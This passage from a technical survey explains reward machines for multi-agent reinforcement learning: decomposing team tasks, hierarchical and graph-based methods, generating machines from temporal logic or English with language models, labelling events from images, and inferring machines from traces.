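These results show that a correct rule saves time and makes separate training possible for tasks that the strict test rejects. The environments are small, and the researchers designed them together with the rules. In their version of the buttons task, they added an event called "signal lights" for squares from which an agent can no longer reach the red button. The experiments do not measure how often an expert would write a false rule for an unfamiliar environment.

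### Valid splits that do not work on the map

The generator split fails the strict test but works because of the map. A split can also pass the test and fail because of the environment. In the repairs task of Shah and colleagues, three robots have to visit the red and yellow stations, which lie in a hazardous region that admits only one robot at a time. The robots do not know this limit in advance, so the designer cannot include it in the reward machine.

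Suppose robot 3 has to visit the yellow station and robot 2 the red one. Robot 3 arrives first, completes its local task and stays there. This keeps robot 2 out of the region, so the team never finishes. The split is valid, since the team would succeed if every robot completed its part. The team fails because one robot's success prevents another's, which violates the assumption of independent dynamics. Training the robots separately would hide the problem, because robot 2 would always find the region empty in its own copy of the environment.

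Other splits are valid but waste time, such as the one in which robot 2 visits both stations while robot 3 stays idle. Shah and colleagues consider it more efficient for robots 1 and 3 to go to headquarters while robot 2 visits the yellow station and leaves the region in time for robot 3 to reach the red station. The best split depends on distances and obstacles that the automaton does not describe.

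In *Automatic Decomposition of Reward Machines for Decentralized Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Smith, Neary and Topcu (2023) choose a split before training. Their search scores valid splits by how many events the agents have and how evenly those events are spread among them. According to Shah and colleagues, the designer can also rate how useful each event is to each agent and require or forbid certain events for an agent.

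The search may leave an event out of every agent's set. For example, if robots 1 and 2 are to hold the meeting, no robot needs the event "robot 3 is at headquarters". The local machines treat such an event as an accident and move to a state from which they can't complete the task. This makes the local tasks simpler but stricter than the original team task. Robot 3 could make an episode fail by passing through headquarters, even though the team's task allows it to go there.

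Without ratings from the designer, the scores depend only on how many events each agent has. Many splits can tie for the highest score, and the scores do not show which suits the map. Smith and colleagues' method saves the designer from searching for valid splits by hand, but someone who knows the environment still has to provide the information needed to tell a fast split from an impossible one.

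### Learning which split to use

Shah and colleagues get this information from training. Their method, LOTaD (Learning Optimal Task Decompositions), uses Smith and colleagues' search to produce ten candidate splits instead of one. At the start of each episode, it picks a candidate and gives each agent its local task. All agents train together in one environment, and the method records how much reward they earn under each candidate.

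Choosing candidates is a bandit problem. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine, because the standard example is a gambler looking for the best of several machines. Trying only the split that looks best may mean overlooking a better one, while trying all of them equally often wastes training time. LOTaD uses an upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus to the estimated value of a rarely tried option. In a standard form of this rule, the score of candidate j after N episodes is

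average reward of j + β √(ln N / nⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of episodes with candidate j, and β sets the size of the bonus. Shah and colleagues use β = 0.5. Suppose that after 100 episodes, the team has tried one split 64 times, with an average reward of 0.5, and another 4 times, with an average of 0.4. Their scores are about 0.63 and 0.94, so the team tries the second one next. The bonus shrinks as the team gains experience with that split.

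The estimates need care because the agents are still learning. A good split may score badly at first simply because nobody has learned the skills for it. Shah and colleagues therefore define the estimated value of a local task after its latest attempt H as a weighted sum of the rewards r₀ to r_H,

V = Σₕ αᴴ⁻ʰ rₕ,

so that recent rewards count more if α is less than 1. In all their experiments, however, they set α to 1. The formula then adds up all past rewards with equal weight and does not divide by the number of attempts. A task that earned 0.4 in each of 100 attempts would have a value of 40, while one that earned 0.8 in each of 10 attempts would have a value of 8. Taken literally, these settings favour splits that the team has already tried often.

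LOTaD also scores a split by the average value of its local tasks, which can be high even when one agent fails. If two robots always complete their parts and the third never does, the average success rate is 67%, even though the team always fails. A split in which each robot succeeds 60% of the time has a lower average, but the team could succeed in up to 60% of episodes.

### Giving each agent a view of the whole task

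Choosing a better split does not by itself make robot 3 leave the hazardous region after its visit. LOTaD also shows each agent the current state of the team machine, alongside that of its own local machine, and gives it a small extra reward when the team completes the whole task. Robot 3 can then learn not to stay in the region while the red station still needs a visit.

All agents use copies of one neural network. Its inputs are the agent's observation, the current split, the agent's progress on its local task, and the team's progress on the whole task. Sharing the network lets the agents reuse skills. For example, a robot that learns to reach headquarters under a poor split can use that skill when a better split later sends it to headquarters and then to the red station.

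When every agent is shown the whole task, the agents still choose their actions separately, but they must all receive every event that moves the team machine. Local event sets were meant to avoid this communication. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that sharing this much information may be impractical in some settings.

The researchers tested LOTaD in five environments:

- **Repairs:** three robots on a 7 × 12 grid.
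- **Cooperative Buttons:** the three-button task, except that any of the three agents may reach the goal.
- **Four-Buttons:** two agents press four buttons, with yellow before red.
- **Cramped-Corridor:** two cooks make and deliver a soup in a kitchen where only one of them can use the pot at a time.
- **Asymmetric-Advantages:** the same soup task, but the cooks are in separate rooms, and each has easier access to different supplies.

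The two kitchens come from Overcooked, a common test of cooperation. Shah and colleagues compared LOTaD with a single split chosen by Smith and colleagues' method, with ties broken arbitrarily, and with a baseline that gave every agent the whole task. LOTaD earned the highest reward in all five environments, averaged over five random seeds. The single split did well when it was a good one, so its results varied more between runs. For LOTaD, they reported the best current reward among its ten candidates. Someone using the trained team would also pick the best candidate, but taking the highest of ten noisy results somewhat overstates LOTaD's performance.

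They then removed the view of the whole task. The team could hardly complete the repairs task, and learned more slowly and less reliably in the cramped kitchen. In the other three environments, where agents do not block each other, the change had little effect. This is fairly direct evidence that an agent that can block its teammates needs to know about their unfinished work, and that searching among splits is not enough.

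In a further test on Four-Buttons with ten seeds, learning was harder with very few or very many candidate splits. A short list may contain no good split, and a long one takes more exploration. LOTaD can only find the best split on its list, and nobody can be sure before training that any of them will work.

### A hierarchy for agents that must act together

Some tasks make every agent depend on every other at almost every step. In the Pass task, three agents have to move from one room to another through a door that is open only while agents hold down two of four buttons. Buttons a and b are in the first room, and c and d are in the second. One solution goes as follows:

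1. Agents 1 and 2 hold down a and b while agent 3 goes through.
2. Agent 1 keeps holding a, agent 3 holds c, and agent 2 goes through.
3. Agents 2 and 3 hold down d and c while agent 1 goes through.

An agent needs to know what both teammates are doing at each stage, so its local event set would contain nearly all events. Projecting the team machine onto that set would produce a local machine almost as large as the original.

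Zheng and Yu (2024) address this problem in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* by arranging the events in levels. The lowest level contains simple events, such as "agent i presses button a". A middle-level event stands for a whole plan, such as the three steps above with unspecified agents i, j and k. The top-level event, "the team has passed", occurs when the agents complete any of the plans. Each event has its own reward machine, which outputs 1 when the event happens.

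A policy at each upper level chooses which events to pursue next and which agents to assign to them. It can choose only assignments that give every agent in its group exactly one role and whose success would move its reward machine to a new state. In the first step of the plan, it might assign agent 1 to button a, agent 2 to button b and agent 3 to the door. Each choice lasts at most 50 time steps. At the lowest level, each agent follows a policy for its current role, such as walking to button a. This policy uses only the agent's own position and the state of the small machine for that role.

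Leaving the agents unspecified makes the description much shorter. A single machine for the Pass task has 32 states and contains 24 different routes to success. The hierarchy covers the same 24 routes with four plans, because three agents can be assigned to the roles in each plan in six ways. Conditions can also combine several events, such as two agents pressing buttons at once. The machines of Neary and colleagues process such events one after another, so they do not suit tasks that depend on events happening at the same time.

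Zheng and Yu compared the hierarchy with three other methods: DQPRM, independent learners that all use the team machine, and a two-level method without the hierarchy of machines. They ran each experiment ten times. In a navigation task, teams of two, three or five agents had to reach the same number of landmarks, and the hierarchy did best at every team size. With enough training, DQPRM also learned the task, but its performance was unstable because agents sometimes reached landmarks at the same moment. The hierarchy also did best in a crafting task where two agents had to pick up certain objects simultaneously. In the Pass task, it learned quickly, while none of the other methods found a way to get the team through the door.

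The Pass result shows that the hierarchy can handle more dependence between agents than projection can. But the designer had already worked out the solutions and written them into the plans. DQPRM and the independent learners had the same routes in the 32-state machine, so they did not fail for lack of this information. The two-level method had only the simple events to work from. If the designer had overlooked a route, a team that used it would get everyone through the door and receive no reward. The hierarchy also needs something to assign roles while the agents work, so its agents are less independent than those trained with DQPRM.

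### When agents affect only their neighbours

Dependence is easier to handle if each agent affects only a few others. *Decentralized Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Reward Machines* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) represents the team as a graph, with an edge between two agents if one can directly affect what happens to the other. Each agent has its own reward machine from the start, and the goal is to maximise the agents' average reward.

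In principle, the value of agent i's action depends on the states of all agents. But influence travels along at most one edge per time step, so an agent more than κ edges away cannot affect agent i's reward until step κ + 1, and discounting makes that reward worth less. Hu and colleagues therefore estimate the value from agents within κ edges and ignore the rest. If no single reward exceeds R, the resulting error is at most

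R γ^(κ+1) / (1 − γ).

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, as in the researchers' experiments, the highest possible return is 10. The bound allows an error of up to 9 when κ is 0 and up to 8.1 when κ is 1, and it falls below 1 only when κ reaches 21. The theorem explains why distant agents matter less, but it gives little information about the accuracy of the small neighbourhoods they used in practice. The researchers also show that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the policies bring little improvement, but this may not be the best joint policy.

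The agents need their neighbours' information only during training. Afterwards, each chooses its actions based on its own state and the state of its own reward machine.

Hu and colleagues first tested the method on six drones that collect packages from two warehouses and deliver them. A drone can pick up a package only if no other drone is trying to at the same warehouse. The best results, close to the optimum, came with κ = 0, when each drone ignored all the others. The researchers suggest that including information about neighbours made the value tables too large to learn well.

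Their second test was a simulation of COVID-19 in the 20 regions of Italy over four weeks. Regions are neighbours if people travel between them. Each day, a region chooses between no restrictions, social distancing, travel controls and a lockdown. Every Monday, its reward machine reads how many days in the past week its hospitals were overloaded and how many it was in lockdown. A region fails its task if either lasts for two full weeks in a row.

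Here, including direct neighbours raised the total reward by 218% compared with ignoring them, and going one edge further added only 4%. With direct neighbours, the method earned 119% more reward than an existing strategy that locks a region down when its intensive care units reach a certain load. But Hu and colleagues designed the reward machine used to score both, and the existing strategy was not built to maximise that score. The machine has no events for deaths or infections, so they affect the reward only through hospital load and lockdowns. The 119% gain therefore does not measure how much better the policy is for public health.

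The graph method doesn't solve the problem of the generator task either, because it starts with one reward machine per agent and has no team machine to compare them with. A designer who wrote "open the door and close the pipe" for agent 1 and "wait for the door, then start the generator" for agent 2 would get no warning that both agents can succeed while the team fails. Hu and colleagues mention splitting a team task into one machine per agent as a possible extension.

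## Can the automaton be derived from a statement of the goal in logic or plain language?

Designers who draw a reward machine by hand can forget a transition or attach the reward to the wrong one. Software can instead build the machine from a goal stated in a formal logic or in English. The machine expresses the intended goal only if the statement describes that goal correctly and the translation preserves its meaning.

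### From a formula to a machine

Linear temporal logic adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". Three of them cover most of the goals in this section:

- **eventually p:** p is true now or at some later step.
- **always p:** p is true now and at every later step.
- **p until q:** q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that.

Camacho and colleagues give examples from a game modelled on Minecraft. They translate "Always avoid zombies" as "always not near a zombie", and "If it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight" as "always, if it is night, the agent is in the shelter". The second formula is stricter than the English may suggest, because an agent still outdoors when night falls has already violated it.

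A third instruction is to make a bridge by collecting wood and iron, in either order, and then using the factory. The formula is

eventually (wood and eventually factory) and eventually (iron and eventually factory).

Each half translates into an automaton with three states: waiting for the material, waiting for the factory, and done. Running the two automata side by side gives nine combinations, but some of these are equivalent. For example, an agent that has only collected wood and an agent that has collected wood and used the factory too early both still need iron and then the factory. Merging equivalent combinations leaves five states:

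| State | What the agent has done | Events that change the state |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | Collected neither material | wood → u₁; iron → u₂ |
| u₁ | Collected wood | iron → u₃ |
| u₂ | Collected iron | wood → u₃ |
| u₃ | Collected both | factory → u₄, with reward 1 |
| u₄ | Finished | none |

The bridge appears in neither the formula nor the machine, so if the agent could make something else at the factory, it would earn the same reward for that.

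The table assumes that the episode ends in u₄. In general, Camacho and colleagues pair each formula with a number and give that number as the reward at every step where the history so far satisfies the formula. Once the bridge formula is true it stays true, so if the episode continued, the agent would earn 1 at every later step. Their formula for the coffee task avoids this with an extra clause, which requires that after collecting coffee, the agent is at the office only at the last step of the history. The clause is there so that the agent earns the reward only once, and it has no counterpart in the English instruction.

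The same rule can turn two sensible formulas into a bad reward. Suppose the designer attaches 1 to the bridge formula and 1 to "always not near a zombie", and the episode ends when the agent finishes the bridge. With a discount factor of 0.9, avoiding zombies forever gives a total discounted reward of 10. Finishing the bridge adds 1 but cuts off all later rewards, so the agent gets the most reward by never finishing. Camacho and colleagues prove that their machine outputs exactly the reward that the formulas and numbers define, but the proof does not cover the choice of numbers.

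The machine can also be much larger than the formula, growing doubly exponentially with the formula's length in the worst case. Camacho and colleagues report that translation tools work well in practice, but Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) argue in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* that translation typically produces large automata that can obscure the original specification. They therefore use temporal logic only to define events, such as a car keeping a safe distance for a given time, and use a reward machine for the stages of the task. They tested this approach on three single-agent tasks.

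### Building a team's machines from a model of its abilities

Some formulas produce machines that are too small to be useful. In the buttons task, the formula "eventually goal" translates into a machine with two states, one before agent 1 reaches the goal and one after. This machine rewards the right outcome, but it has no intermediate stages for the agents to learn from or divide among themselves. The need to press the buttons comes from the environment, so a formula that states only the goal leaves it out.

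Varricchione and colleagues add these facts through an abstract model of the environment. They write the goal in alternating-time temporal logic, whose formulas describe what a group of agents can bring about. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p until q) is true if group A has a strategy that guarantees "p until q". They use a fragment of this logic in which the group is always the whole team and each goal has a single temporal operator: "next", "always" or "until". The buttons goal is

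⟨⟨team⟩⟩(true until goal).

Since "true" always holds, this means that the team can eventually reach the goal.

The abstract model lists the situations that can arise, what each agent can observe, which actions each agent has, and what those actions lead to. For the buttons task, it has five states, from "nothing pressed" to "goal reached". Its actions are pressing each of the three buttons, going to the goal, and waiting. The model includes the rules about who can press which button and when, but no coordinates or walls, so an action such as "press green" stands for a series of moves that agent 2 must learn.

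A model checker, a program that tests whether a formula is true of a model, then looks for a winning strategy. Varricchione and colleagues use one called MCMAS, which tries one strategy after another and stops at the first that works. The strategy has to be uniform, meaning that an agent chooses the same action in any two states it cannot tell apart. This is the strategy for the buttons task:

| Buttons pressed so far | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
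|---|---|---|---|
| None | press yellow | wait | wait |
| Yellow | wait | press green | wait |
| Yellow, green | wait | press red | press red |
| All three | go to goal | wait | wait |

Agent 1 cannot observe the green button, so it has to do the same thing in the second and third rows, and it waits in both. Agent 3 cannot observe the yellow button, so it waits in the first two rows.

The path this strategy takes through the model becomes the team reward machine. Its events are yellow, green, red and goal, in that order, with a reward of 1 for the last. It has five states instead of the hand-drawn machine's eight because, in the model, pressing the red button together is a single action, so no states are needed to track who arrives first. The construction also adds an error state for broken conditions, which this goal does not need.

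For the local machines, the software merges the states that each agent cannot tell apart:

| Agent | States that merge | Local task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | after yellow, after green | yellow, red, goal |
| 2 | after red, after goal | yellow, green, red |
| 3 | the start, after yellow; after red, after goal | green, red |

Apart from the steps onto and off the red button, these are the local tasks that Neary and colleagues obtained by projection.

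### What the guarantee covers

Varricchione and colleagues prove that the local machines together output the same reward as the team machine at every step, so the designer does not have to test for bisimilarity. Their theorem applies only to traces the team can produce while following the chosen strategy, whereas Neary and colleagues' theorem applies to every trace. For example, the new theorem does not cover a trace in which red and goal come before green, but such a trace cannot occur on the buttons map.

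Uniform strategies can also prevent a bad split. In the generator task of Corazza and colleagues, agent 2 cannot see whether the pipe is closed, and projection produced local tasks that both agents could complete while the team failed. Suppose the designer models starting the generator during the flood as a dead end. Agent 2 must act the same way whenever the door is open and the generator is off. If it waits, the team never finishes, so it has to start the generator. Agent 1 must therefore close the pipe before opening the door. Its local task becomes "pipe, then door" instead of "pipe and door in either order", and the trace "door, generator, pipe" no longer completes it.

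The designer also learns before training if the model contains no winning strategy. If the model left out agent 3's ability to press the red button, the checker would report that the formula is false, and the software would build no machine. If the model wrongly allowed agent 2 to press red alone, the checker would not detect the mistake and could return a strategy that fails on the real map. Varricchione and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each transition in the model has a joint policy that eventually brings it about from every situation the abstract state covers. They acknowledge that a useful model meeting this requirement may not exist.

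Part of the goal may also end up in the model. With only one temporal operator, the designer cannot directly write "meet, and afterwards go to your goals". The model can include a lasting fact, "the team has met", and the formula can require a state in which this is true and all the agents are at their goals. Someone who reads only the formula must trust that the model makes this fact true at the right moment. The fragment also cannot express goals such as meeting again and again forever. Varricchione and colleagues point to another logic, GR(1), from which C. Zhu and co-authors derived team machines in 2024. Each logic can express tasks that the other cannot.

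### Tests of the generated machines

Varricchione and colleagues compared generated and hand-drawn machines by training agents with DQPRM, in which each agent trains alone with its local machine. In the buttons task and the ten-agent rendezvous, agents using the generated machines did about as well as agents using the hand-drawn machines of Neary and colleagues.

They then increased the rendezvous team to 25 agents. The agents learned to finish in about as many steps as the team of ten, but MCMAS took 23 hours to find a strategy. Separate training keeps each agent's learning problem small, but the model checker still has to find a strategy for the whole team. Varricchione and colleagues call this search a possible bottleneck, though they note that studies of cooperative learning rarely use more than ten agents.

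A third test used a continuous environment called WaterWorld, in which two pursuers chase three moving targets and capture them by touch. In the simpler task, pursuer 1 must capture the first target, then pursuer 2 the second, and then both must capture the third at the same moment. In the harder task, the pursuers first capture one target each, then swap targets, then capture the remaining one together. The pursuers with generated machines learned both tasks, though their results varied widely, with quartiles about 500 steps from the median in the simpler task and about 1,000 in the harder one.

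A centralised baseline trained on the same rewards never completed either task. But its rewards depended on a sequence of captures, and it had no reward machine to track which captures it had already made. Neary and colleagues gave their baselines memory flags to avoid this problem. The WaterWorld result shows that generated machines can work in a continuous environment, but not how much of the advantage came from separate training rather than from knowing the current stage.

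### An order that nobody asked for

Varricchione and colleagues also generated a machine for a single agent that has to bring coffee and mail to an office without breaking decorations. The goal allows the agent to collect the two items in either order, but the generated machine requires mail first because it contains only the one strategy that the model checker happened to return.

The loss in reward depends on the map. Suppose the agent starts at one end of a corridor, with the coffee 2 steps away, the mail 6 and the office 8. It can collect and deliver both items in 8 steps by walking straight down the corridor, but it gets no reward because the machine doesn't count coffee picked up before the mail. To get the reward, it has to walk to the mail, back to the coffee and then to the office, which takes 16 steps. With γ = 0.9, the discounted reward is 0.21, compared with 0.48 for the 8-step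 route if the machine accepted either order.

The designer's formula is correct, but the translation introduces a mistake. The mistake doesn't show in the agent's results either, because an agent that always takes the detour earns the machine's highest reward. A person could find it by comparing the machine with the goal, for instance by running the trace coffee, mail, office through the machine.

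In the experiment, an agent using ordinary Q-learning learned faster with the more restrictive generated machine than with the hand-drawn one, which allows both orders. With counterfactual updates, the agent learned faster with the hand-drawn machine. Varricchione and colleagues think this is because the hand-drawn machine has more states, and so provides four updates per step instead of three.

A maximally permissive reward machine removes the restriction by including every way of reaching the goal that the model allows. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) constructs one for single agents using automated planning. The designer lists abstract actions with their preconditions and effects. An algorithm then finds all partial-order plans, which fix the order of two actions only when one must come before the other. For example, an agent can build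 an iron bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed. Each bridge has one partial-order plan, and since the agent can collect the two materials in either order, the machine accepts four complete sequences.

The 2024 paper proves that the best policy under such a machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine made from any single plan. That policy is also the best for the goal itself if the planning model is adequate, meaning that the fastest solution passes through the steps of some plan in the model. If the designer forgot that grass can be used for a bridge, the machine would allow only plans that build the bridge from iron.

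Varricchione and colleagues tested the method on bridge, gold and gem tasks, with ten maps of 41 × 41 squares for each task. Agents with permissive machines found better solutions than agents with single-plan machines but learned more slowly, most noticeably when the agent could collect either gold or a gem. On one map for this task, the agent with the permissive machine collected the gem and finished in 60 steps. An agent restricted to collecting gold using a rope bridge took 63 steps, and one restricted to an iron bridge could not complete the task after 10 million training steps.

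The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions. The construction also gives different histories separate machine states even when they lead to the same situation. If an agent has to collect five items in any order and then deliver them, the machine uses 326 states to record which items the agent has collected and in what order. It would need only 32 if it ignored the order.

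With a permissive machine, teammates can also follow valid plans that don't work together. If one agent fetches iron for an iron bridge while the other takes wood to the toolshed for a rope bridge, they finish neither bridge. Varricchione and colleagues noted in 2026 that the agents would have to agree on a plan, for instance by communicating. A machine that fixes one strategy avoids this problem but excludes other solutions that the goal allows.

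### Reaching a goal while keeping a condition

The office task has the form "p until q", where p means no decoration is broken and q means the agent has delivered both items. If the agent breaks a decoration, the machine moves to its error state and the agent earns 0 for the rest of the episode. An agent that stands still for the whole episode also earns 0.

Varricchione and colleagues call it counterintuitive to give a reward of 0, rather than a negative one, for breaking the condition, but they need this for their bounds on the team's success rate. With rewards of only 0 and 1, the expected undiscounted return is the probability of success. If breaking the condition earned −1, the return would mix the probabilities of success and of damage, and the bounds would no longer apply. They point out that the optimal policy still has to keep the condition, since only success earns a reward.

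An optimal policy may still risk violating the condition. Suppose a short route to the office takes 5 steps but has a 20% chance of breaking a decoration, while a safe route takes 10 steps. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.52, and the safe one 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The agent therefore takes the short route and breaks a decoration in one episode out of five. If breaking one at the third step earned −1, the short route would be worth 0.36 and the agent would choose the safe one. Without such a penalty, an agent that has no chance of finishing also has no reason to avoid breaking decorations.

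With "until", the condition only has to hold before the goal is reached, so an agent that breaks a decoration in the same step as the delivery still earns a reward of 1. If the designer wants the condition to hold in that step too, the formula has to include it in the goal.

For goals of the form "always p", the machine does output −1 when p fails. Both forms require that every agent can observe a violation, which may be hard when the condition concerns a part of the map that only one agent can see.

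### From English to a machine

Language models can write reward machines from English descriptions. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, on four grid tasks. Each model received a list of events and descriptions of the environment and the reward, and made five attempts at each task. The researchers checked by hand whether each machine gave exactly the described reward. The newer model, o3, was right in all 20 attempts. GPT-4o was right in 15 and failed every time on the most complex task, in which an agent has to visit six objects in a set order of colours. The researchers' own machine for this task has 10 states and 18 transitions. Each of GPT-4o's attempts at it had a single wrong transition, which was enough to change the reward.

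The descriptions in this test were already close to a formal specification. The one for the six-object task takes about 90 words to state the amount of reward, when the episode ends and what happens if the agent visits an object too early. Even so, a description can differ from the intended task. In the paper's list of tasks, the agent in the "Safety" task has to visit a red, a blue and then a green object, but the description given to the language models has the order red, green, blue, so a correct translation of one version would be wrong for the other.

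*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) used shorter instructions, such as opening both the drawer and the window, for 12 tasks set on a grid, with a simulated robot arm or in a 3D room. The language model, Gemma-4-31B, also received a description of the environment and in some cases its physical constraints. It generated ten reward machines for each task. When it had to choose the events itself, 114 of the 120 machines were equivalent to one written by an expert. The other six were malformed in ways that software can detect, such as one event leading to two different next states. When the researchers supplied the events, all 120 were equivalent to the expert's.

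These results depended on the model splitting each task into parts and writing a machine for each part, which software then combined. When the model wrote the whole machine at once, only 87 of 120 machines were equivalent, even with the events supplied. It failed in all 30 attempts at the three robot-arm tasks that can be done in several orders. A machine for such a task needs a path for every permitted order, and leaving one out changes the goal it expresses.

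To test equivalence, Parac and colleagues compared which sequences of up to 15 steps complete each machine's task. This requires a correct machine for comparison, which a designer with a new task does not have. Someone would instead have to inspect the generated machine or run example traces through it, and people may not read such specifications correctly.

Language models can also write the reward as ordinary program code. *The End of Reward Engineering (2026)* recommends this for teams and argues that "The robots should work together efficiently without collisions" is more expressive than any numerical reward function. But the code still has to output a number, so it has to set a trade-off between saving time and risking a collision, which the sentence leaves open. According to *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design (2026)*, language models have already generated rewards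 for teams of robots and for platoons. In the methods it reviews, the model receives evidence about how training went and has to infer which incentives caused a failure. With a reward machine, a designer can catch some mistakes before training by running a trace through the machine and reading off the reward.

### Recognising events in images

A correct machine is of little use if the agent cannot tell when an event has happened. Most of the methods described so far use hand-written labelling functions with access to the simulator's internal state. Li and colleagues instead trained a neural network to recognise events from labelled examples, and agents used its output to work out their rewards. On the four grid tasks, their agents learned to perform well when judged by the true labels. For comparison, they also trained a network to predict the reward for whole tasks directly. On a simulated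 robot, agents trained with this second network earned high predicted rewards but almost no true reward.

Parac and colleagues used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to label events without training it for the task. It labelled 99.6% of cases correctly on the grid and 85.7% with the robot arm. Its accuracy for "the window is fully open" was 59.0%, lower than the 63.9% it would have scored by always answering "no", since the window was open in 36.1% of frames.

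Parac and colleagues limit the damage from wrong labels by keeping a probability for each machine state instead of assuming that the machine is in one particular state. They also use known constraints, such as that a locked drawer cannot open. In the task of closing and locking the drawer and window, agents that trusted every label succeeded 16% of the time. Tracking probabilities without the constraints did not help (13%), but using both raised the success rate to 53%. With perfect labels, agents succeeded 97% of the time. Across all 12 tasks, the method succeeded in 53% to 100% of episodes and did better than three methods without reward machines.

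Parac and colleagues trained the agents with machines and events written by experts, so these success rates do not measure the whole process from English to behaviour. They tested translation and learning separately, so the results include no agents trained on the six malformed machines.

Both papers tested only single agents. For a team, the translation would also have to specify which agents can cause each event and which events each agent reads. Labelling errors could add up when several agents have to confirm the same event. The vision-language model recognised an open drawer in about 90% of the frames that showed one. If three agents each had to confirm that the drawer was open from their own images, with the same accuracy and independent errors, all three would succeed only about 73% of the time.

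## Can the automaton be learned from experience?

Sometimes a task has a reward that nobody has written down as an automaton. The reward may come from a simulator's code or from a sensor that detects success at the end of an episode. Software can then infer a reward machine from traces and their rewards.

### The smallest machine that fits

In the five-square rendezvous, two agents have to meet and then return to their starting squares. Suppose the learner does not know this and observes only the events "meet" and "home" and the reward after each one. It looks for the task completion machine with the fewest states that reproduces the rewards in every observed trace.

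| Trace | Rewards | What it shows | Three-state machines that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| home | 0 | "home" alone does not finish the task | a two-state machine is enough |
| meet, home | 0, 1 | "home" finishes the task after "meet" | 6 |
| home, home | 0, 0 | "home" leaves the machine in u₀ | 3 |
| meet, meet, home | 0, 0, 1 | a second "meet" leaves the machine in u₁ | 1 |

The first two traces rule out a machine with only an initial and a final state, because "home" earns 0 in one and 1 in the other. The learner needs a third state, u₁, so that "meet" leads from u₀ to u₁ and "home" then finishes the task. It does not know whether "home" leads from u₀ back to u₀ or to u₁, or which of the three states "meet" leads to from u₁, so 2 × 3 = 6 machines remain. If the learner picks a machine in which "home" leads from u₀ to u₁, that machine predicts a reward for staying at home for two steps.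 The third trace contradicts this prediction, and the fourth leaves only the intended machine.

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) combines this search with Q-learning for reward machines. The agent trains with its current machine and stores any trace whose rewards differ from the machine's predictions as a counterexample. After each counterexample, the software searches for the smallest machine that fits all the stored traces. It writes "a machine with k states fits" as a logical formula and raises k from 1 until a solver finds a solution. Without the preference for small machines, the learner could give every trace its own branch, and the resulting machine would predict nothing about new traces. The search is slow for large machines because deciding whether a machine with at most k states fits is NP-complete.

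If the agent keeps exploring and episodes are long enough, the method converges to an optimal policy and a reward machine that reproduces the environment's reward. In one test, a simulated car earned a reward only for reaching its destination while obeying right-of-way rules. The agent learned to do this within 100,000 steps, while two methods that did not infer a machine still earned almost no reward after two million.

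*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites earlier work showing that the smallest machine may not be optimal when agents see only part of the environment. For example, an extra state could record that a teammate has opened a door out of sight, even if predicting the reward doesn't require that state.

### One machine for each agent

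In *Learning Reward Machines in Cooperative Multi-Agent Tasks*, Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and Russo (2023) tried to infer a team reward machine for the buttons task, but the search reached its one-hour limit. In the two-agent rendezvous, the team never completed the task in a million steps, so the learner had no successful trace.

They therefore infer a local machine for each agent. As in the method of Neary and colleagues, each agent practises alone and observes only its own position and local events. It also receives a signal when its own part is complete. Learning then alternates between the policy and the machine:

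1. The agent starts with a machine that has an initial and a final state and no transition between them.
2. It acts and updates its value tables with Q-learning for reward machines.
3. If it completes its part, or if the machine reaches its final state too early, the software adds the trace to its examples and searches for the smallest machine that fits.
4. If the machine has changed, the agent discards its value tables and starts them again.

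A successful trace also provides unsuccessful examples. If "green, 3 on, red" completes agent 3's part, then "green" and "green, 3 on" do not, because otherwise the episode would have ended earlier.

Ardon and colleagues tested the method on 7 × 7 grids with five random seeds. In both tasks, teams with learned machines reached the maximum reward, as did teams with hand-drawn machines. Agents without these machines never solved the rendezvous task. They did solve the buttons task, and although they took longer to train, they eventually needed fewer steps to complete it than the agents with machines.

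Agent 2's learned machine lacked one transition from the hand-drawn version, in which "2 off" undoes "2 on". It would therefore accept the sequence "yellow, green, 2 on, 2 off, red". This does no harm on the buttons map, because "red" cannot occur there while agent 2 is off the button, but it would matter if the button stayed active after an agent stepped off.

The separate completion signals also mean that someone has already divided the task, and the algorithm does not check whether the learned machines together represent the team's task. In the generator task, if agent 2's completion signal came after "door, generator", the algorithm would learn the same faulty local machine that projection produced.

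### Machines that refer to kinds of objects

A machine that names individual events can become large even for a simple task. If the task is to visit two yellow checkpoints in any order and then a goal, the machine needs five states, because it must record which checkpoints the agent has visited. With six checkpoints it would need 65.

*FORM* (Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) uses first-order logic, which can refer to "all yellow checkpoints" or "any blue checkpoint". Its first-order reward machine for this task has three states however many yellow checkpoints there are, so the machine that software has to infer and people have to read is smaller. To test an "all" condition, the machine keeps a list of the events since it entered its current state. The agent also gets a yes-or-no flag for each of the six yellow checkpoints, so its policy still has to deal with up to 64 combinations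 of flags.

Several learners take turns controlling one body on the grid. Each non-final machine state has its own learner, which acts only while the machine is in that state. When the task is complete, the learners that took part divide the reward equally, so two learners would receive 0.5 each. The learners are formally a team, but they never act at the same time and cannot block each other.

The researchers compared first-order and ordinary machines on three tasks:

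| Task | First-order machine | Ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Visit both yellow checkpoints, then the goal | Correct after 3 rounds of policy training | Correct after 4 rounds; the agent learned more slowly |
| Visit any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, avoiding lava | Correct | Correct; similar speed |
| Visit any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones, number 7, then the goal | Correct; five states | Search timed out; needs two more states and twice as many transitions |

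They then reused the first task's machine and policies on maps with four and six yellow checkpoints. Only the learner responsible for the checkpoints needed retraining, and the agent learned much faster than when trained from scratch.
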